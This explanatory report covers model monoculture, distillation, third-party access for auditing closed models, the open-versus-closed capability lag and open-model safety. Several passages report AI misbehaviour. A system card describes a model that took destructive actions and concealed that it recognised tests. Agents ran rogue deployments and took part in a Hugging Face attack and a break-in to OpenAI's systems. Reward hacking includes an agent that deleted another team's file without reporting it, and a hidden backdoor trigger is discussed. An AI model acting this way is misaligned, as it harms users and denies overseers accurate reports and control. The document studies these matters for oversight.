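Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies ranked applicants randomly and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company ranked them with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got no interview. The rate was somewhat higher if every company used a recent model, and much higher if they all used the same model.

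Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since some applicants may be unsuitable for the job. But if one model underrates a qualified person, the other models may too. Applying to more companies would then help much less than it seems to.

In a second simulation, each company could hire only one person. The companies hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models made similar errors. Accuracy mattered more than variety, so being different is not a good enough reason to choose a bad model. The companies did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But the applicants who got jobs were happiest with their employers in that case, because several companies wanted the same people and those people could choose among them.

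The harm from monoculture therefore depends on how the models are used. In hiring, a job that one applicant loses may go to another. But if several models checking prescriptions or looking for security flaws all miss the same danger, nobody benefits except perhaps an attacker.

### Whether distilled models add variety

Downloading an open-weight model may not avoid a closed model's mistakes, because some developers train their models partly by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If Claude wrongly treats two medicines as safe to take together, and a developer trains a new model on Claude's answers, the new model may learn the same error. A hospital that uses both models could then get the same wrong answer from each.

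Kim and colleagues did not test distillation, so it is uncertain how much variety it removes. Their results give some reason for concern, because two models on Hugging Face with the same base architecture shared about 8 percentage points more of their wrong answers, and distilled models have something similar in common. But developers also train their models on other data and in other ways, so a distilled model is not a copy and probably adds some variety, though less than an independently trained model.

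A distilled model can still be an excellent backup against losing a service, even if much of its training data came from Claude. The hospital only needs to be careful about using the two models to check each other.

An organization that uses one AI model to check another's review of prescriptions can measure how often both make the same mistakes. It can give both models a few thousand old prescriptions for which pharmacists already know the right answer, then count how many dangerous ones both miss. If each model misses 5% of the dangerous prescriptions and their errors are independent, both should miss about 0.25%. If the result is closer to 5%, the second model is hardly helping as a checker. Kim and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards track shared errors too. Most would need no new tests, because they already give every model the same questions.

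## Whether outsiders can check closed models

A hospital can test two models for shared mistakes without help from the companies that made them, because it needs only the models' answers. Outsiders need more access to find out what a model could do with its safeguards off, how it learned an unwanted behavior, or what a stronger model is doing inside the company. In 2026, the companies largely decided who got that access.

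### Five kinds of access

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests and read the answers, like any customer | Whether the product makes particular mistakes, and whether particular attacks get past its safeguards |
| Service without safeguards | Question the model with its filters off, or a version that has not learned to refuse | What the model could do for someone who broke the safeguards or stole the weights |
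| Model internals | Read the weights and the model's internal activity as it works, and perhaps alter them | Some of the causes of an answer, including things the text leaves out |
| Training records | Search the training data, the developer's documents and its own test results | How a behaviour arose, and whether the developer had seen it before |
| Internal deployment | Examine the models that staff use, read logs of their work and interview people | What unreleased models do inside the company, and whether its controls work |

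In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a RUSI task force of evaluators, AI companies and security experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use a shorter scale taken from Jacob Charnock and others. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and sometimes lets the tester train the model further. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

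How much access testers have matters for detecting the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. Suppose a model obeys a plotter whenever a request contains a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases. A tester who can only prompt the model and read its replies would need about ten billion years to try them all, even at a million per second. A tester who can see the model's internals could look for unusual activity instead of guessing the phrase, and one with the training data could search for the examples that produced the loyalty. Neither search is sure to succeed, but both are feasible.

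*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case against relying on black-box access alone. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, which they choose based on their own assumptions. They may also misjudge why the model gave an answer, because they don't know how the developer designed it. The paper concludes that a rigorous audit may need both access to the model's internals and information about its training process and safeguards.

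Testers have another reason to examine the internal activity of more recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the underlying model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressions as it took them. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere, and a tester who reads only the text would miss some cases of that recognition.

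Anthropic made these discoveries about its own model, and its staff ran most of the tests in the document. Outside organisations ran some too, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. But readers mostly have to trust Anthropic's account of what it saw inside the model.

### What wider access puts at risk

Companies have a serious reason to limit access, since much of what helps someone test a model would also help someone steal it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls. As a result, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

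Hurel and colleagues try to make such dangers comparable in what they call an Access–Risk Matrix. For each kind of access, they rate how much it contributes to each kind of security failure. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they give none:

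| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Altering the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

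Some researchers conclude that every kind of access to a closed model carries some risk and that the ability to alter the model's internals carries the most. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test make all the other risks worse.

Sending requests, the access in the first row, can help someone get past safeguards or copy part of a model by distillation. Companies accept those risks and sell this access to millions of customers because the customers pay. Giving a few vetted testers deeper access would add different risks, but a company can control those testers much more closely. They could study the model on the developer's machines. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure environments from which testers cannot export the weights, logs of every session, logins that expire automatically, and background checks.

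The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues developed them through three workshops and consultations with 39 specialists, and they admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier AI companies took part in the workshops, so the group had reason to take the companies' security worries seriously. The matrix rates only the dangers of access and does not estimate how many serious faults each kind of access would uncover. A regulator would need that estimate to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

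### Fable 5's hidden limit

The hidden policy that Konwinski criticised was a safeguard in Fable 5. When a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models, such as the design of AI chips or of systems for training a model across many of them, the safeguard deliberately made Fable 5's answers worse. It did this by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Willison (2026) highlights the original wording, which said the new safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5's limits on biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, openly passed requests to an older model.

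Anthropic worried about helping other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop customers willing to break it. The limit would also have protected Anthropic's business. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* infers that the company had rivals in mind, especially Chinese ones.

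Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. According to the original text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these requests would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But an evaluator testing how well Fable 5 can do AI research has to send such requests, and would have recorded a poor result without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

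Goldman reports strong criticism from people who often disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen the imbalance of power. Other critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model properly or use it for research in the public interest.

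The day after releasing the model, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Users of its apps now see a notice when Claude passes their request to an Opus model. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. But Anthropic kept the limit. Mowshowitz thinks that was right, because a company can legitimately refuse to help competitors build frontier models. He thinks the serious mistake was the secrecy.

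A visible limit is much better for testers because they can at least report which results it affected, but it still prevents them from measuring the ability it restricts. In a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June, a METR employee wrote that permanent use of Fable 5's safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Another commenter said that Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, did not have a version without the safeguards. Anthropic chose which evaluators got access to the underlying model. METR tested that model's research abilities before release, and Anthropic reports that the results agreed with its own.

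The critics also learned of the hidden limit from page 13 of a 319-page document that Anthropic published, not by testing the model. If the company had not disclosed it, outsiders might have taken much longer to notice, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one.

### Models that outsiders never see

Tests of Fable 5 reveal little about stronger models that Anthropic has not released. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be made safe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier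 models for internal use only.

Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face in July supports this, since about 95% of the AI agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An inspector who checked only OpenAI's products would have had no reason to look at that model.

*Model access for third-parties* gives five reasons why a company's staff may have better AI than outsiders. The company may never release its best model, or may release it months later. It may put safeguards on the public version that do not apply to its staff. Outsiders may be unable to afford as much use, or may not be allowed to train the model for their own tasks. The essay predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months.

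A lag of that length matters more if AI progress accelerates. The essay illustrates this with a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model. In June 2028, the best internal AI would make software research 2.8 times as fast, and AI three months older would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 times and 9 times. Outsiders with the older AI would lose less than a third of the speedup in 2028 but almost nine-tenths of it in 2029. These numbers are speculative, and according to the essay, the gap would probably be smaller outside software research. Still, a delay that seems harmless now could later leave outside researchers unable to keep up with the models they are meant to check.

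The essay is mainly about letting outsiders use strong models to speed up their own work. One commenter pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as being able to see its internals and train it further. A company could therefore give every safety researcher a fast subscription to its best model and still leave them unable to investigate why it behaves as it does.

Outsiders have examined unreleased models with the companies' agreement and learned things they could not have learned from public products. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the exercise. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments",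 in which agents run without permission, but could not make them very robust against active efforts to shut them down.

### An investigation on the company's terms

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR had also published what it thinks such an investigation requires, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Comparing the terms with METR's requirements shows how far OpenAI met them.

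| What METR thinks investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that made up the rest |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
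| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were outside the agreed questions |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on two, but the company invited them back twice when they needed more data. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

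METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. Those three questions may matter most to someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

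Within these limits, the investigators could check some of what they received. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But they had to rely on OpenAI for other assurances, such as its statement that it had not edited the transcripts. They also had too much to read in the time available, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them.

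Some readers on the forum LessWrong were scathing in their discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can redact it and its authors depend on the company's goodwill for their next invitation. This reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies to cooperate if necessary.

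METR's investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The report was unflattering to OpenAI, so the inquiry had some value even though it required the company's consent. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an inquiry at all, and another company could have refused.

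### Rules and promises in December 2026

European law comes closest to requiring developers to give outsiders access. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define appropriate access and that no common standard exists. For example, Anthropic might consider two weeks with a hosted model sufficient when an evaluator wants two months with the weights.

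Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission is in a much stronger position than METR because it can fine a company that refuses. But a university that suspects a fault in Claude has no similar right, and would have to persuade the Commission to investigate.

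The United States has relied on promises from companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and the White House task force set deadlines for four of its goals, but the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

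The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By the end of January, they must also write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates for standards and board reviews.

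The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The task force had also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. None of the four deadlines concerns what auditors may see. An auditor could confirm from a company's policies that it has a rule against unsafe internal use, but would need logs and staff interviews to find out whether employees follow it.

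Government testers have more experience. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and it tested the hacking abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's model before the June release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Government testing also depends on consent, which governments as well as companies can withhold. The White House, for example, temporarily banned sharing new models with British testers.

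Developers also run their own access schemes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give vetted security specialists more freedom to use the models for defensive work, and Anthropic has been setting up something similar for biology. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of no equivalent for the limits on AI research, which Fable 5's critics objected to. OpenAI went further in an individual arrangement with METR, giving it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions for its tests before release. The employee-like access that Amodei proposed would be broader still.

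Finding out which evaluators have what access can be hard. A METR employee said that METR had commented publicly only on its access to models it had already evaluated. One commenter defended this silence, arguing that a company that grants one group special access may face requests from many others, and might then grant less. Others replied that a company can easily ignore such requests, and that evaluators should be free to complain publicly when they lack the access they need. The second view seems more convincing, because customers and regulators may mistake a limited check for a thorough one if evaluators don't disclose what they couldn't test.

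### Closed weights or a missing duty?

Publishing a model's weights would give outsiders two of the five kinds of access: to the model without its safeguards, and to its internals. It would not give them access to the training records or any unreleased models. An outsider can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and still not know how Moonshot trained it or which models Moonshot's staff are using now. Even if OpenAI had published the weights of every model it sold, METR could not have run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

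A closed company, by contrast, can grant all five kinds of access without publishing anything. METR has already studied internal models, read agents' private reasoning and questioned staff, though it never got all the access it wanted. The main obstacle to checking the most dangerous systems is therefore that companies can refuse access or set its terms, and closed weights matter less. A law could remove that obstacle, but it would have to specify who chooses the questions and dates, whether investigators can run the model, and what the company can remove from the report. METR depended on OpenAI on all these points. The law would also have to require strong security, because the theft of a frontier model during an audit could do more harm than the audit prevented.

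Closed weights are a bigger obstacle for ordinary research. Even if the law required companies to give outsiders access, they could safely admit only a limited number of vetted testers, and most scientists would not be among them. Those left out could not repeat an experiment to check the result. A company can also withdraw a model before anyone else has studied it. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its internal model, closing it even to its own researchers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, by contrast, can return to the same version years later.

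## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well on general tests as the best public closed model had three months earlier. Other estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten, partly because researchers use different tests and count from different dates.

### Turning a score into months

The lag is the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. Raschka calculated it with an index that Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 177 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Fable 5.2, had 368.

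The measured lag depends on the dates chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so customers who were happy with a hosted service had waited only 52 days.

The measured gap also depends on the index. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On Raschka's index, Kimi only matched Fable 5.1.

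### Why the estimates differ

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of about four months since January on its general index, slightly more than in October 2025. Averaging over several months smooths out the jumps between releases. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag of a single model is much less certain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

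Mozilla compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR measures this length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours.

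Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is fragile and comes from a simplified analysis, and Epoch found that the gap was widening slightly.

Other researchers have compared particular abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, both cover hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Zhipu's June model with closed ones in several subjects. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

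| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability and hacking | 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

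Epoch's two figures show open models further behind in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the difference between Epoch's figures may come from the tests or the date.

Whether a test is public seems to matter more. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data. CAISI's software results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in well-known programs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The second test may also be harder, which would explain part of the wider gap. Even so, a hospital should probably expect a longer lag than the headline figures indicate, because its own work is more like a private test than a public one.

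Researchers also disagree about the long-term trend. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that uses Artificial Analysis scores, estimates that a month earlier the gap was near its widest, at almost ten months, and that it had narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. The ten-month figure is based on DeepSeek V3, but Cloutier and colleagues judge that this model had nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then only seven months old.

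### The government assessment of Kimi K3

British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for milestones ranging from crashing the program to running any code it chooses on the victim's machine.

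In a study of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi never reached the last and most serious milestone, which the leading American models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

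With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but a single success shows that the model can do it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Real companies may be harder targets, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The testers switched off the filters and other safeguards around the American models to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So the gap in raw ability is probably larger than the gap in what an ordinary criminal could get each model to do.

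The assessment was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the testers to run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June, five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The institute concludes that the gap has roughly held since July, though the best open models have become considerably more capable.

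### Where open models keep up

CAISI's July assessment shows how much the gap varies by task. The scores are percentages. The closed models again ran without their outer safeguards.

| Task | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
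| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models in mathematics and science, but the tests were too easy to show much difference between any of the models. GLM-5.2 was clearly behind on tasks that required working with software for a long time.

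The newer Kimi K3 did well at some of that work. In Mozilla's comparison, it ranked first at building web pages, which developers judged without knowing which model had made them. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on real software repairs, scoring 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6.

Open models were weaker at professional office work and at handling very long documents. On office work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. A hospital may notice little difference between open and closed models when summarizing short letters, but it might notice a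 larger one when searching a patient's entire medical history.

The gap also depends on the hacking task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, better than Fable 5. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed only 3 even once. That was still the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. UK AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated network.

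### How followers stay close

Developers who are behind benefit from knowing what has worked for others. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the training method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek published a method for its own reasoning model, R1, which other developers could build on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see the design of its network.

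The compute needed to train a model to a given level also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, little more than a quarter of what GPT-4 took in 2023, yet it scores about 22 points higher on Epoch's index. It also scores within 2 points of GPT-5 with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. A company with fewer chips can therefore match last year's best models even if it could not have built them first.

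Distillation probably explains part of this saving, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn a good solution without repeating the long, compute-intensive trial and error that first produced it. The new model's total does not include the compute that went into the stronger model.

However, a model trained by distillation can learn only from what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. That is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples to copy. But developers can teach such skills in other ways, and Zhipu improved GLM-5.3's hacking by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios.

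### What could widen the gap

Matching a leading model's capabilities takes less compute than reaching them first, but the frontier keeps advancing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot was so short of compute in July that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3.

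Closed developers may also gain a technical lead by training models directly on users' feedback, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts. Anthropic can see when a customer rejects Claude's answer, while Moonshot gets no such feedback when a hospital runs Kimi on its own servers. The newsletter also predicts that the long-term gap will depend more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue to attract further investment.

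Stricter limits on distillation would remove a shortcut for followers, but GLM-5.3's practice sessions suggest that they would still make progress. Closed developers could also keep their best models for internal use, where competitors cannot query them. Raschka notes that developers may have reached Kimi's score privately before any public model did. If internal models are three to six months ahead of public ones, as *Model access for third-parties* predicts, Kimi is six to nine months behind the best internal models.

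### What a few months are worth

Open-weight models are a practical alternative for many users because they trail closed ones by only a few months. If Fable 5.1 was good enough for a hospital's letters in September, Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be good enough now. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, although that model was months behind the frontier. Customers that cannot use Chinese models have a weaker alternative, because Ergo is about twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi.

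UK AISI treats the lag as time to prepare for misuse, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, the Anthropic researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself.

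Finding a security flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Companies may therefore have to deliver fixes much faster to benefit from open-weight models trailing closed ones by several months.

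Uren (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious people, so organisations need to prepare for it. The argument is persuasive for software, where defenders can do a lot in half a year. It is less persuasive for biology if Amodei is right that defending against a new pandemic weapon would take years, because even a ten-month lag would be too short.

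## Whether open-weight alternatives are safe

An open-weight model can be good enough for a hospital's work and still be unsafe. A safe alternative to a closed frontier model has to do the job, be free of the closed provider's control, and have safety that others can check. For many tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro already meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge because "safety" covers several properties:

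- The model behaves well as released. It does its work honestly and refuses dangerous requests.
- Its safeguards survive modification, so people cannot easily remove them by training the model further.
- Someone can watch how people use the model and stop them if necessary.

### What depends on the host

A model's basic behaviour comes from its weights, so it is the same wherever the model runs. Monitoring depends on whoever runs it.

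| Property | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well as released | Depends on the model and the provider's filters | Depends on the model and the host's filters | Depends on the model and any filters the user adds |
| Safeguards survive modification | Only the provider can change the weights | The host controls its own copy but no others | The user can change anything |
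| Someone can watch its use | The provider | The host | Only the user |

If a hospital rents Kimi from a hosting company, that company can log requests, filter answers and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. A hospital that runs Kimi itself has to do these things itself. TechInformed reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that, before connecting an AI agent to real data, organisations decide who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

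These precautions protect the hospital and its patients. But a criminal can download the same weights and run them without the filters, so a model that is safe for a hospital to use can still be dangerous to publish.

### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This cheating, called reward hacking, means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

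Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
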